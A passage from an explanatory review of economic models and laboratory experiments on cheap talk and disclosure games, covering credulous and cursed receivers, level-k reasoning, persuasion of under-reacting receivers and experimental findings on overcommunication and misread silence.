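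Ottaviani and Squintani conclude, perhaps counterintuitively, that receivers of both kinds do better when credulity is more common. Suppose again that the scale runs to 100 and the bias is 5. A receiver who is certain to be credulous has an average squared loss of about 24, because the sender in effect makes the decision and wants an outcome only slightly different from the one the receiver wants. A receiver who is certain to be rational loses about 159 in the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium, because the messages are vague.

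They therefore warn that educating naive receivers can reduce the amount of information senders reveal, and suggest reducing the sender's bias instead, for example by cutting ties between experts and interest groups. The warning has some merit, but its importance depends on which kind of error matters. If education made every receiver rational, it would eliminate the average error in the sender's favour but leave receivers with less precise information.

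Kartik and colleagues make a similar case for rules that separate a bank's research from its investment banking. If all investors were rational, the bank itself would lose from its bias and would want to separate the two. When some investors are credulous, the bank profits from misleading them and may have to be forced into the separation.

Credulity doesn't have to produce deception, though. Ottaviani and Squintani show that if credulous receivers are rare enough, the vague equilibria of ordinary cheap talk also survive. For each interval of states, the sender names the number that a rational receiver would choose anyway, so a credulous receiver chooses it too and nobody is misled on average. But these equilibria require odd beliefs. A rational receiver who heard a slightly lower number than usual would have to conclude that the state was higher. The inflated equilibrium also requires odd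 beliefs, at both ends of the scale. A rational receiver must attribute an unexpectedly low report to the highest state, and an unexpected report near the top to the lowest.

### Correcting for part of a distortion

In signal jamming, if managers add *a* to their output and employers subtract only a fraction δ of *a*, the adjusted output is too high by (1 − δ)*a*. This calculation extends Holmstrom's model and does not appear in his paper.

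The manager in the two-year example adds $5,000 because each extra dollar raises next year's wage by 50 cents. The manager adds the same amount whether employers deduct $5,000, $3,000 or nothing, because the deduction depends on employers' expectations, which the manager cannot change. Employers who deduct too little therefore give the manager an undeserved raise but no extra incentive to distort.

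If employers instead took 10 percent off whatever output they saw, an extra dollar would raise the wage by only 45 cents, and the manager would add $4,500.

If employers correct by deducting a fixed sum, the average error shrinks in proportion as they get better at correcting. In the analyst's market, however, a larger share of sophisticated investors leads to more exaggeration and leaves the average error unchanged. The manager stops distorting when the penalty becomes too large, so the amount of distortion doesn't depend on how gullible employers are. The analyst faces no penalty for exaggerating and stops only when the credulous investors have moved the average far enough.

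### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005) proposed a model in which every receiver makes the same kind of mistake. They named it *cursed equilibrium* after the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction overpays by forgetting that the other bidders must have thought the prize was worth less. A cursed receiver knows how often senders stay silent but partly ignores how silence depends on what the sender knows. The parameter χ measures the degree of this mistake, from 0 for a rational receiver to 1 for a receiver who sees no connection between the sender's silence and knowledge.

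Take the disclosure game with five equally likely states, and suppose that senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. The right guess after silence is 1.5. A fully cursed receiver learns nothing from silence and guesses the overall average, 3. A partly cursed receiver guesses somewhere in between:

(1 − χ) × 1.5 + χ × 3 = 1.5 + 1.5χ

A sender with a 2 prefers silence if this guess is above 2, which happens once χ exceeds 1/3. A sender with a 3 never strictly prefers silence, because even a fully cursed receiver guesses only 3.

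Unraveling can still happen when χ is above 1/3. If only senders with a 1 stay silent, the guess after silence is 1 + 2χ, and a sender with a 2 would join them only if χ exceeded 1/2. Between 1/3 and 1/2 there are two equilibria, one in which senders with a 2 disclose and one in which they stay silent.

| χ | Who stays silent | Guess after silence | Right guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
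| 0.4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 and 2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 and 2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

In the top row, senders disclose exactly as they would to a rational receiver, but the receiver still overrates those who say nothing. A high disclosure rate is therefore not enough to show that receivers interpret silence correctly.

With cheap talk, the same mistake makes people too sceptical of good news. In the car lot example, a rational buyer who hears "good" raises the estimate from 40 to 57 percent. A buyer with χ of one half raises it only half as far, to about 49 percent, while a credulous buyer raises it to 100 percent.

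The cursed buyer also underreacts to bad news. Only owners of bad cars admit that a car is bad, but this buyer still gives such a car a 20 percent chance of being good. The two errors cancel out, so the buyer's average estimate over all 100 cars is the correct 40 percent. They cannot cancel in the disclosure game, because a sender who discloses proves the number, so only silence can be misread. Cursedness therefore favours senders on average when they can only disclose the truth or stay silent, but not when they can say anything.

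### Level-k reasoning

Equilibrium requires players to correctly predict each other's strategies, which people playing a game for the first time may not be able to do. Models of level-k reasoning assume instead that people think only a fixed number of steps ahead. Crawford (2003) introduced such players into the study of communication. Kartik and colleagues describe his model as one of messages about intentions in a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

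As a rough analogy, suppose a striker announces a side before taking a penalty kick. The simplest striker tells the truth, and the simplest goalkeeper believes it. A striker who expects to be believed lies, and a goalkeeper who expects a lie dives the other way. A striker who expects the goalkeeper to do this tells the truth, so the same honest announcement can come from a very naive player or a fairly sophisticated one.

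On a numerical scale with no top, the lies grow instead of reversing. If the analyst's bias is $5, an analyst who expects to be believed adds $5. An investor who expects this subtracts $5, so an analyst who thinks one step further adds $10, and so on. The investor's error depends on how many steps each side takes:

| | Analyst adds $0 | Analyst adds $5 | Analyst adds $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor subtracts $0 | 0 | +$5 | +$10 |
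| Investor subtracts $5 | −$5 | 0 | +$5 |
| Investor subtracts $10 | −$10 | −$5 | 0 |

The average error is *b* times the difference between the average numbers of steps that senders and receivers take. If these averages are equal, the average error is zero, even though many individual investors are wrong. Receivers under-correct on average only if they take fewer steps than senders on average, which seems plausible if the senders are professionals.

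In a disclosure game, each step of reasoning carries the unraveling argument one step further. A credulous receiver guesses 3 after silence. A sender who expects this guess stays silent with a 1 or a 2 and is indifferent about disclosing a 3. A receiver who anticipates this strategy guesses 1.5 after silence. A sender who expects a guess of 1.5 also discloses a 2, and a receiver who anticipates that guesses 1. With more states, the argument takes more steps, so people who reason only a few steps ahead stop further from its end.

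### Persuading a receiver who under-reacts

A sender who commits to a test and reports the full result cannot exploit a receiver's trust in false claims, but may still exploit, or have to work around, a receiver who updates incorrectly. In De Clippel and Zhang's *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2022), the sender knows the receiver's updating rule and designs the test accordingly. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026), the sender has to discover the rule by trial and error. The paper's motivating examples are AI assistants and automated warning systems, whose users may give algorithmic advice too little weight.

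Their receiver moves only part of the way from the prior belief to the correct one. If *w* is the weight it gives the evidence, its belief is

(1 − *w*) × prior + *w* × correct belief

This has the same form as a cursed receiver's belief, with *w* in place of 1 − χ.

Recall the prosecutor whose judge initially thinks the chance of guilt is 30 percent and convicts at 50 percent. If the judge under-reacts, a report that makes guilt exactly as likely as innocence is no longer enough. The formula in Pan and colleagues' model shows how much stronger the evidence must be:

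| Weight on the evidence | Chance of guilt that a "guilty" report must imply | Convictions per 100 | Wrong verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 30 innocent people convicted |
| 0.5 | 70% | 43 | 13 innocent people convicted |
| 0.3 | 97% | 31 | 1 innocent person convicted |
| 0.25 | no report is enough | 0 | 30 guilty people acquitted |

Up to a point, a stubborn judge makes better decisions than a rational one, because the prosecutor has to run a more accurate test. If the judge gives the evidence a weight below about 0.29, even proof of guilt wouldn't lead to a conviction, and the benefit disappears.

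Pan and colleagues prove that persuasion never leaves this kind of receiver worse off, on average, than receiving no evidence at all. The receiver abandons its default action only when its belief, which has moved too little, favours doing so, and the correct belief then favours it even more strongly. This protection depends on the receiver under-reacting to evidence. If a judge over-reacted and convicted when the true chance of guilt was only 40 percent, the prosecutor could obtain 75 convictions, 45 of them wrongful, and the judge would have done better to acquit everyone.

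Pan and colleagues give an example in which a sender who knows about the receiver's bias can be either more or less dangerous than one who doesn't. Recast as a sale, the example has a product with a 10 percent chance of being good and a buyer who can order nothing, a little or a lot. A small order gains the buyer 4 if the product is good and loses 1 if it is bad, so it is worth placing once the chance reaches 20 percent. A large order gains 54 or loses 51, so it is better than a small one only above 50 percent. The seller earns 2 from a small order and 10 from a large one.

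A seller who thinks the buyer is rational tries to win a large order with a test whose favourable result implies a 50 percent chance that the product is good. If the buyer gives the evidence a weight of 0.2, a favourable result raises the buyer's belief to only 18 percent, and the buyer orders nothing. A seller who knew the weight would use a test whose favourable result implies a 60 percent chance, which is just enough to win a small order. The buyer would then gain 1/3 on average.

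If the weight is 1/3, the ignorant seller's test raises the buyer's belief to about 23 percent. The buyer places a small order on evidence stronger than necessary and gains 0.30 on average. An informed seller would weaken the test until a favourable result implied only a 40 percent chance, and the buyer would gain 0.25. So the receiver benefits when the sender knows about the bias if the evidence would otherwise be too weak to act on, but loses if it would otherwise be stronger than the sender needs.

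A sender who meets the same receiver many times can learn the weight with little loss. The prosecutor loses a few convictions if the evidence is slightly too strong, but all of them if it is slightly too weak. Pan and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with strong evidence and weakens it in steps, switching to much smaller steps after the receiver refuses to act. Over *T* rounds, the sender's total loss compared with knowing the weight from the start grows only in proportion to log log *T*, which rises by roughly a quarter between a million rounds and a trillion. They prove that no method can do better in general. However, they assume that the receiver's weight never changes, and a receiver who noticed the evidence getting weaker might respond.

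### Telling the models apart

Inflated messages are poor evidence of credulity. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, senders inflate even though lying is penalized and every receiver is rational, because a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it is. Kartik and colleagues describe a case where the penalty is *k* times the square of the lie and inflation approaches *b*/*k* in high states. A researcher who saw only the messages could not distinguish this from the inflation of *b*/α predicted when some receivers are credulous. Kartik and colleagues add that a sender may inflate merely because it wrongly believes that some receivers are credulous.

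The receivers' beliefs are more revealing. Suppose cars average 5 on a quality scale, every seller adds 2 points, and the seller's bias is 1 point. Compare what different receivers believe after a boastful claim, after a modest claim, and after silence in the five-state disclosure game when senders with a 1 or a 2 say nothing:

| Receiver | After "8" | After "4" | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
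| Rational | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Credulous | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Makes half the right correction | 7 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Cursed, with χ of one half | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| Reasons one step less than the sender | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The boastful claim is the best test for cursedness, because only the cursed receiver is too pessimistic about the car after hearing it. After the modest claim, all four kinds of imperfect receiver are too optimistic. A receiver's response to silence cannot show whether the receiver is cursed or makes half the right correction.

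Averages can also hide differences between individuals. A group that is half credulous and half rational has average beliefs of 7, 3 and 2.25, the same as a group in which everyone makes half the right correction. An experimenter needs data on individuals to tell the two groups apart, because answers would form two clusters in the mixed group and only one in the uniform group. The difference matters for policy because a warning aimed at everyone would be wasted on the rational half of the mixed group, who already correct fully.

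Another way to test the models is to tell senders that more of their receivers are sophisticated. Senders in the market model should then exaggerate more. Level-k senders should too, but in jumps the size of their bias. Senders in the signal-jamming example shouldn't change what they do, as long as employers deduct a fixed sum.

The shape of the relationship between the truth and beliefs can also help. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (Munif, Couthures and colleagues, 2026) models credulous and rational listeners together. People hold opinions between −1 and 1 and want their listeners to agree with them. Listeners also give weight to their own opinions and to other speakers, so a speaker has a reason to exaggerate. If every listener gives a speaker's message half weight, the speaker wants to appear to hold an opinion twice as strong as their real one.

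Credulous listeners then take an opinion of 0.3 to be 0.6, and any opinion above 0.5 to be 1. Rational listeners cannot trust such fine distinctions, so speakers can convey only a few broad positions to them. If there are three, "neutral" covers opinions within 1/7 of zero, and all other opinions count as for or against. On a graph, credulous listeners' beliefs would rise steeply and then flatten at the limit, while rational listeners' would rise in steps.

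In this model, speakers on both sides exaggerate away from the centre, so the errors of credulous listeners cancel out in a balanced population. The average error could therefore be zero even if almost every listener overestimated how extreme other people are.

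## Laboratory games in which the sender may lie

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the sender's bias, tell the receiver what it is and record the true state behind every message. They can then calculate how much the sender exaggerated, how much the receiver subtracted and what the remaining error cost. Cai and Wang (2003) collected such data at UCLA, mostly from undergraduates. The figures below come from their working paper, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. The published article, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, reports the same pattern.

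### Cai and Wang's game

In each round a computer drew the state from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, all equally likely, and showed it to the sender. The sender sent the receiver one of these numbers, or had the computer pick one at random from a set such as "7 or 9". The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. For a state *s*, an action *a* and a bias *b*, the payoffs in points were

receiver: 110 − 10 × |*s* − *a*|^1.4

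sender: 110 − 10 × |*s* + *b* − *a*|^1.4

A receiver who guessed the state correctly earned 110 points. One who was off by 2 earned about 84, and one who was off by 6 lost about 13. Both players saw the bias and the payoffs on their screens and learned the true state at the end of the round. The software reassigned the roles each round and never paired the same two people twice, so nobody could build a reputation.

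Cai and Wang tested four levels of sender bias. At 0.5, overstating by a full step would make a trusting receiver overshoot the sender's preferred action, so complete honesty is an equilibrium. At 1.2, the most informative equilibrium separates only states 1 and 3 from the rest, and at 2 it separates only state 1. At 4, messages carry no information in equilibrium and the receiver always chooses 5.

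The three main sessions produced 70 plays at each of the two smallest biases, 390 at a bias of 2 and 580 at a bias of 4. Each cell below gives the equilibrium prediction, followed by the actual result.

| Bias | Correlation of state and message | Correlation of message and action | Correlation of state and action | Receiver's points | Sender's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 / 0.916 | 1.000 / 0.965 | 1.000 / 0.876 | 110.0 / 101.8 | 106.2 / 99.1 |
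| 1.2 | 0.750 / 0.896 | 0.866 / 0.924 | 0.866 / 0.830 | 95.4 / 93.5 | 89.5 / 88.8 |
| 2 | 0.500 / 0.734 | 0.707 / 0.794 | 0.707 / 0.618 | 87.4 / 83.7 | 72.4 / 75.0 |
| 4 | 0.000 / 0.391 | 0.000 / 0.542 | 0.000 / 0.207 | 71.6 / 65.8 | 29.5 / 36.9 |

All three correlations fall as the bias grows, which supports the central claim of Crawford and Sobel's theory. At every bias above 0.5, however, senders revealed more and receivers relied on messages more than they would in equilibrium, which is the overcommunication mentioned earlier.

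More communication than predicted didn't always lead to better-informed decisions. At a bias of 2, the receiver's action tracked the state less closely than in equilibrium, even though messages tracked the state, and actions tracked the messages, more closely than predicted. In equilibrium, the receiver knows how the sender uses each message, but in the laboratory a receiver might subtract the bias from an honest message or fail to subtract it from an exaggerated one.

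### The remaining error at a bias of 4

The largest bias is the most revealing case because any trust in the sender departs from equilibrium. The table covers all 580 plays and compares the best response to these senders with receivers' average response.

| Message | Times sent | Average state | Best response | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.87 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.76 | 3 | 4.09 |
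| 5 | 80 | 3.25 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.07 | 4 | 4.79 |
| 9 | 332 | 5.96 | 6 | 6.61 |

These counts give an average message of about 7.2 and an average state of 4.9, so senders inflated by roughly 2.2 points. This is well below the bias of 4, partly because a sender who sees a 9 has no room to exaggerate. The average action was 5.6, so receivers subtracted about 1.6 of the 2.2 points. The remaining error, 0.64 points, was about a sixth of the bias. In the model of a market with some credulous investors, the average error equals the whole bias, but only if the scale has no upper limit.

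The message "5" shows why receivers found it hard to correct for the bias. Senders sent it 80 times. The state was 1 in 35 of those cases, as it would be if the sender had added the full bias of 4, and it really was 5 in another 23. On average, a receiver would have guessed too low by subtracting 4 and too high by subtracting nothing. Oddly, the average state was slightly lower when the message was "5" than when it was "3".

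In equilibrium, receivers would have ignored every message, so by that standard they look quite gullible. They look much better when compared with the best response, which their average action exceeded by between 0.6 and 1.3 points after each message. They were right to react more to a "9" than to a "1".

Receivers earned less at this bias than they would have in equilibrium (65.84 points per round instead of 71.59), while senders earned more (36.89 instead of 29.46). These receivers would have earned more if they had never read a message, which shouldn't happen to a rational receiver.

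Cai and Wang ran one session of 31 rounds entirely at this bias, and calculated what different kinds of receiver would have earned against the senders in it:

| Receiver | Points per round |
|---|---|
| Believes every message | 58.16 |
| Always chooses 5 | 71.59 |
| Plays the best response | 76.56 |
| Actual average | 65.67 |

A receiver who interpreted the messages well could therefore gain about 5 points a round from them, but actual receivers finished 6 points behind someone who ignored them.

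Receivers lost so much, even though their average action was fairly close to the best response, because individual receivers reacted very differently to the same message. After a "7", when the best action was 4, 37 percent chose an action from 1 to 3 and 20 percent chose one from 7 to 9. The counts imply that if every receiver had taken the average action for the message they received, they would have earned about 76 points, within 2 points of the maximum. So most of the loss came from the variation between receivers, and only a small part from the average tilt in the sender's favour. A warning that made all receivers slightly more suspicious would have done little to raise their earnings.

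Two further sessions suggest that receivers' trust is a more robust finding than their loss. Cai and Wang lowered the exponent in the payoff formula from 1.4 to 1.2 and then to 1, which reduces the penalty for large errors. Receivers still relied heavily on messages at a bias of 4, but they earned 80.5 points against an equilibrium prediction of 79.7 in one session, and 86.5 against 86.0 in the other. Neither difference is statistically significant. This is consistent with scatter causing the loss, because disagreement lowers earnings less when large errors are penalized less.

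The second of these sessions also tested whether receivers were deferring to an expert. One time in ten, the computer showed the sender a randomly drawn number instead of the state. Receivers trusted the messages about as much as before. But senders still saw the correct number 92 percent of the time, because the random number sometimes matched the state, so a receiver could reasonably have kept treating them as experts.

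### Why senders reveal so much

The receivers' trust made some sense because the senders were more honest than they would be in equilibrium. The two main explanations researchers have offered for this honesty are that people dislike lying and that they reason only a few steps ahead.

Cai and Wang sorted the 32 people in the long session by how they played in each role:

| Senders | Number | Receivers | Number |
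|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 2 | Believed the message | 3 |
| Added the bias | 8 | Assumed the sender had added the bias | 3 |
| Always said "9" | 10 | Always chose 5 | 11 |
| Played the best response | 4 | Played the best response | 9 |
| Fitted no type | 8 | Fitted no type | 6 |

These counts are rough, because the types overlap and a person counted as a type if at least about 60 percent of their choices fitted it, but they suggest that thoroughly credulous receivers were rare. Two people were both truthful as senders and trusting as receivers. Against this group of receivers, a sender who always told the truth could expect about 23 points a round, while the best strategy earned about 50. We can't tell from choices alone whether a truthful sender hates lying or hasn't thought of it, because the message is the same in either case.

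Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, used eye tracking on senders to look for the difference. Their game used states, messages and actions from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0, 1 or 2. Pairs drawn from a group of six played 45 rounds while a head-mounted camera recorded the sender's gaze every four milliseconds and measured pupil width.

Senders looked at their own payoffs more than at the receiver's, and focused too much on the row of payoffs for the true state. Those whose messages suggested one step of reasoning tended to look up the payoffs needed for that step, while those who seemed to take two steps looked further along the table. Senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. This could reflect guilt or mental effort, but Wang and colleagues think effort fits the gaze data better, because guilt wouldn't obviously make people look up different payoffs.

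These signs also contained information that receivers never saw. By combining the message with the sender's eye movements, Wang and colleagues could predict the state about twice as often as expected under equilibrium theory. A receiver with these predictions would have earned 16 to 21 percent more. This estimate assumes the receiver has laboratory equipment and a statistical model, so it does not show whether people can spot lies unaided.

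Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment without eye-tracking on 118 students in Taiwan and added a simpler version with three states. When the bias was zero, senders in the five-state version sent a false number only 8 times out of 245, and receivers departed from the message 4 times, so people evidently understood when they had no reason to deceive each other. When there was a bias, overcommunication appeared again. In both versions, between 12 and 14 percent of senders were best described as truthful, but the share who added the bias fell from 39 percent with five states to 25 percent with three.

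Hsieh and Wang infer that people reason further in simpler games. That is plausible, but everyone played the three-state version second, so 20 rounds of practice may also have helped.

The best-known evidence for a dislike of lying comes from Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment, which had two states, two messages and two actions. Senders lied more often when they had more to gain or when the receiver had less to lose. They were also less willing to take money at someone else's expense when they had to lie to get it than when they could choose the same division directly. Concern for the other person could explain the first result, but the second suggests that people mind the lie itself.

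Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to find out which explanation accounts for overcommunication. In their main game, the sender sees a colour, which is equally likely to be blue or green, and can say that it is blue, green or either. The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. The table gives each side's payoff.

| Receiver's choice | Sender's payoff if blue | Receiver's payoff if blue | Sender's payoff if green | Receiver's payoff if green |
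|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing and always chooses the safe action, Z. But a selfish sender who expects the receiver to think less carefully may have no reason to lie. Suppose the colour is green, and the sender expects the receiver to choose Z on hearing "either". The sender then earns 50 by saying "either", but only 30 by falsely saying "blue", even if the receiver believes it. A more sophisticated receiver would work out that senders say "blue" when the colour is blue, take "either" to mean green and choose Y. The sender would then earn only 10 by saying "either", and would do better to lie.

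Lafky and colleagues put two people in each role to learn what people were thinking. Teammates exchanged opinions about how to play and had a financial incentive to be sincere. The same people also did a task in which they reported private information to the experimenter, with no receiver. In the main game, they knew whether the current round would count towards the other side's pay.

The vast majority of truthful messages were best responses to what the senders believed about receivers, though few of those beliefs matched equilibrium. Honesty in the solitary reporting task poorly predicted honesty in the game. Lafky and colleagues also found no evidence that concern for the other side's earnings affected communication. These last two results held when they repeated the experiment without teams or questions about beliefs.

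This is fairly good evidence that limited reasoning matters more in this game. However, the result is partly due to the payoffs, since a sender who sees blue earns the most by saying so and being believed. The result also doesn't contradict Gneezy, because people can dislike lying even if that dislike seldom determines what they do in this game.

Why senders are honest matters less to a receiver than how often they are. In the blue and green game, X is the best answer to "blue" if at least four in seven such claims are true. If every sender who sees blue says so, X is still the best answer as long as no more than three quarters of the senders who see green lie and say "blue".

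Some evidence suggests that this kind of trust can last. Blume and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar structure. Senders with good news managed to identify themselves, which cannot happen in equilibrium, and this pattern was very stable.

### Receivers who trust too little

If senders are more honest than theory predicts, a receiver who follows the theory will be too suspicious. Suppose half the senders who see green in the game above say "blue" and the other half say "green". A receiver who acts on the message earns 62.5 on average, while one who always plays safe earns 50.

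Receivers in the Taiwanese experiment were slightly too suspicious. After hearing "5", the highest possible message, they chose 3.4 on average, but Hsieh and Wang calculate that the best response was 4, because senders who saw a 1 or a 2 rarely said "5". Receivers were still too trusting relative to the equilibrium action, which was 3 at the largest bias. The gap between 3.4 and 4 may be partly an effect of whole numbers, since the ideal action could be a little below 4. In the UCLA experiment, receivers' average response to the highest message was too trusting, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the game and the senders.

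Senders can also exploit receivers' suspicion. Lafky and colleagues cite Matthias Sutter's 2009 experiment, which used Gneezy's game and found that a significant proportion of senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it. The receiver has only two actions to choose from, so rejecting true advice means taking the wrong one. By Sobel's definitions, such a sender deceives without lying. The share of true messages in an experiment is therefore higher than the share of senders who meant to be helpful.

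### Numbers and ordinary language

A sender who can only choose a number has few ways to mislead, but letting senders be vague seems to have made little difference to how much they revealed in Cai and Wang's experiment. In one of the extra sessions, senders could transmit a vague message such as "7 or 9" without the computer picking a number from it. They used vague messages in 157 of 496 plays. At a bias of 4, the correlation between state and message was 0.391, the same as in the main sessions.

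Ordinary language lets a car seller give reasons, make promises or sound reluctant to sell, which ranges of numbers don't. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, question whether limited sets of messages are adequate for studying overcommunication, and compare numbers with natural language. Blume and colleagues cite work by Charness and Dufwenberg in which messages people wrote themselves had an important psychological effect that ready-made messages lacked. This is a reason to be careful about applying results from numerical games to conversation, though it doesn't establish whether receivers would make larger or smaller errors there.

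Conversation also lets the receiver ask questions. In experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer, which Blume and colleagues also describe, pairs of people matching cards of unfamiliar figures settled on shorter descriptions when the listener could reply. Both partners wanted the same outcome, so the experiments do not show whether questions help a receiver whose partner wants to mislead.

### Experience, stakes and hidden motives

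Receivers in the 31-round session didn't learn from their mistakes, even though they saw the true state after every round. They earned 67.8 points per round in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six, and Cai and Wang found no clear trend in either direction.

They contrast this with a 2001 experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, in which receivers did become less gullible and senders less forthcoming. Participants in that experiment played for 60 rounds, met each partner about ten times and saw a summary of how everyone else had played. A buyer who sees only his own purchases may need a long time to learn how much sellers exaggerate, but he could learn much faster from a public record of claims and outcomes.

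The UCLA receivers also had little money at stake. In the long session 50 points were worth a dollar, so a receiver who read messages badly earned about 12 cents a round less than one who ignored them. Higher stakes might make receivers more careful, but they would also give senders a stronger reason to exaggerate, so the effect on receivers' errors is hard to predict.

Perhaps the least realistic feature of these games is that the receiver knows the sender's bias exactly. This makes them a clean test of whether people correct for a known motive, but it removes the difficulty of working out what the motive is. Minozzi and Woon (2016) kept that difficulty in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*. Two senders, each with private information about their own preferences, sent messages to the same receiver at the same time, and there were many possible states and messages. Equilibrium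 predicted behaviour poorly, and senders consistently exaggerated. Unlike in the 31-round session at UCLA, behaviour changed with experience: exaggeration grew and communication unravelled.

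## Laboratory games in which the sender may only stay silent

When senders can stay silent but cannot lie, theory predicts that all those with anything better than the worst news will disclose it, so silence implies the worst. In the laboratory, most senders disclose, but receivers think too well of those who don't.

### What senders withheld and what receivers guessed

Jin and colleagues (2021) ran their disclosure game with 324 people at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, the sender saw a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose "report" or "skip". If the sender skipped, the receiver saw a blank message area, and the instructions explained what a blank meant. Receivers could guess the number in steps of one half.

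A correct guess earned the receiver 110 points, and a guess that was off by 1 earned 90. The sender's earnings depended only on the guess, and ranged from a loss of 29 points for a guess of 1 to a gain of 110 for a guess of 5. The software formed new random pairs every round.

Across all sessions, senders reported 11.0 percent of 1s, 44.5 percent of 2s, more than 80 percent of 3s and more than 90 percent of 4s and 5s. In equilibrium they would have reported every number above 1.

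The participants were in three groups. The first kept the same roles throughout and got no feedback on the results. The second also got no feedback, but the software reassigned roles every round. In the third, roles changed and both players saw the true number, the guess and their own earnings after each round. Jin and colleagues also ran a version with the numbers 1 to 10, and repeated the original game with 212 people at New York University.

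| Group | True average of withheld numbers | Average guess after silence | Overestimate | Implied cursedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 1.73 | 2.24 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 1.80 | 2.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Changing roles, feedback | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| New York, changing roles, no feedback | 1.63 | 2.08 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Ten numbers, changing roles, no feedback | 2.62 | 3.42 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

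The last column, calculated from the averages, shows how far the guess lies from the true average of the withheld numbers towards the average of all numbers, as a fraction of the distance between the two. The average of all numbers is 3 in the five-number game and 5.5 in the ten-number game. For the fixed-role group, the fraction is (2.24 − 1.73)/(3 − 1.73), or 0.40.

This value fits the senders' behaviour rather well, because it lies in the range where, in the model, senders with a 2 may either report it or stay silent. Without feedback, senders reported about 42 percent of their 2s.

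However, the calculation treats every overestimate as cursedness, and some receivers were confused, guessing wrongly even when the sender had told them the number. After excluding five people who got most of the disclosed numbers wrong, Jin and colleagues estimate that this confusion was equivalent to about 11 percent of guesses in the fixed-role group being random. Random guesses average 3, so the calculation counts them as cursedness. Removing them would lower the fixed-role figure from 0.40 to about a third.

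Jin and colleagues' own model allows for confusion and for concern about the sender's earnings. They estimate the weight on naive beliefs at 4 to 59 percent in the fixed-role group and 0.1 to 14 percent in the group with feedback. The ranges are wide because receivers could only guess in half-point steps, so many beliefs lead to the same guess.

Most of the estimates for individuals are close to either no naivety or full naivety. The average naivety of 0.40 therefore seems to reflect a mix of people who understood what silence implied and people who didn't, more than everyone making 60 percent of the right correction.

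Receivers' loss of 9.3 to 13.3 percent of the best attainable payoff covers only rounds in which the sender stayed silent. In the fixed-role group that was about a third of rounds, so misreading silence raised the average guess over all rounds by less than 0.2 points. Senders always wanted a guess of 5, which is 2 points above the average number, so the error was less than a tenth of the senders' bias. In Cai and Wang's cheap-talk game, it was about a sixth at the largest bias. The two games differ in other ways, but a ban on lying evidently protects even receivers who are bad at interpreting silence.

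### Why withholding paid

After the last round, the researchers asked participants what receivers had guessed, on average, when the sender said nothing. Those who had played as senders answered 2.27 in the fixed-role group, where the true figure was 2.24, and 2.14 in the group with changing roles and no feedback, where it was 2.28. Over 85 percent of senders' choices were consistent with reporting a number only if it was at least as high as the guess they expected after silence.

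Senders with a 1 had the most to gain from knowing this. In the fixed-role group, receivers guessed 1.25 on average when a sender reported a 1, and almost a point higher when a sender said nothing. A sender with a 3 would have lost about three quarters of a point by hiding it.

Withholding was profitable, as Jin and colleagues conclude, but only barely for senders with a 2. The average guess was 2.24 after silence and 2.20 after disclosure, where it exceeded 2 because some receivers guessed above the number on their screen. The small difference may be why these senders were so divided over whether to disclose.

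Receivers were less accurate about senders. Without feedback, they thought senders had reported about 27 percent of their 2s, when the true figure was 42 percent. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. So they overestimated how often silence concealed a 2 or a 3 and underestimated how often it concealed a 1. In the fixed-role group, 743 of the 884 silences concealed a 1 or a 2.

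These beliefs were closely related to receivers' guesses. If one receiver's beliefs implied an average withheld number one point higher than another's, the first tended to guess about 0.7 points higher. This suggests that receivers were wrong about senders, not merely bad at arithmetic. But the researchers asked about beliefs only at the end and didn't pay for accurate answers, so some people may have reported beliefs that justified their guesses.

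In the groups with changing roles, people hid low numbers in some rounds as senders, yet as receivers they underestimated how low other people's hidden numbers were. Without feedback, they fell about 5 percent short of the best attainable payoff as senders and 13 percent short as receivers. Their average guess after silence was no lower than that of people who were only receivers.

Neither kindness to the sender nor risk aversion explains the high guesses. In New York, 26 participants guessed a withheld number again when their guess no longer affected anyone else's pay. If they had been guessing high to help the sender, their guesses should have fallen, but they rose by 0.2 points, a change that was not statistically significant. Jin and colleagues calculate that a moderately risk-averse receiver should guess only about 0.06 points higher than a risk-neutral one.

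### Reasoning about what is missing

A sender sees one number and has to predict one guess. A receiver who sees a blank screen has to imagine what senders with each of the five numbers would do, and then work out which are likely to stay silent. Jin and colleagues suggest that this *hypothetical thinking* makes the receiver's task harder. They cite Esponda and Vespa (2014), who found that people struggle with it in voting games, where a voter should consider what must be true of the other votes if his own decides the result.

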